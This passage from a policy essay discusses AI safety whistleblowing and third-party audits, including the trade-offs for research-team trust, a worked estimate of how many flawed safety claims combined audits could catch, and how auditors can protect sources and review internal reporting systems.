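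Whether disclosures can replace third-party review depends on how quickly a competent person can check a report. If a first look takes two days, checking all 15 reports takes 30 days of an expert's time, which seems a modest amount of time for finding six bad safety claims. If no one at the agency understands the research, each report could lead to months of letters between lawyers. The reasonable-belief standard removes some careless reports, but it can't remove honest errors without also discouraging people who are right. A mistaken report may even do some good. In version B, an outside check could show that the leak was harmless, which would give the managers a better basis for their claim.

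The objection about trust is harder to answer. Research depends on people telling colleagues when they are unsure. If a half-formed doubt in a team chat might end up in a complaint to the state, people will write down fewer doubts, and the research will get worse. Former Meta researchers say the company's lawyers began to screen and edit sensitive studies after Frances Haugen's disclosures. A team may also stop sharing information with a member it suspects of reporting it, whether or not she did.

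Whistleblowing can damage trust within a research team, though confidential reports to a regulator should do less damage than leaks to the press because they don't embarrass anyone in public. Silence can also damage trust, since people who have watched a manager publish a result the whole team knows is bad are unlikely to be candid with that manager afterwards. The risk to trust is still a reason to prefer arrangements in which outsiders routinely see research records, so that outside scrutiny doesn't depend on one colleague deciding to blow the whistle.

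### How disclosure and audits can support each other

Legislators have begun to put whistleblower protections and third-party audits into the same bill. The draft Great American AI Act includes both, and would require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Illinois has enacted both, but it left the auditor off the list of people employees can safely report to.

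Allowing such reports could make a considerable difference. In the invented example, someone both knows about a flaw and is willing to report it in 24% of cases. Suppose all these people told the auditors, who then examined every reported claim and 30% of the others. If the auditors still found only 60% of the flaws in the claims they examined, they would find 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 28% of all the flaws, compared with 23% from disclosure to the state and a random audit working separately. In practice, a good tip should also raise the 60%, because the auditors would know what to look for.

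The auditors could protect their source by hiding the tip among their other work. If they examine ten claims, only one of them because of a report, the managers cannot easily tell which. Private interviews with all the safety staff would give similar protection, since the person who mentioned the leaked test items would be one of perhaps fifty who spoke to the auditors that week. A government office that suddenly asks about one test gives its source much less protection.

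Auditors can also check the company's own reporting system. SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous internal reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but no outsider has to see them. An auditor who read a year's reports could pick out those about flawed tests and find out whether anyone had rerun the tests. If several hundred safety staff had filed no reports, the auditor might reasonably ask whether they trusted the system.

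An audit can also give an employee a claim that is easier to check. Suppose an auditor publishes a report that the company ran its deception test once, but a researcher remembers twenty runs. She can tell the Attorney General that the auditor did not receive nineteen sets of results, without having to persuade a lawyer that the test was scientifically unsound. An official with no training in AI can then ask the company where those results are.
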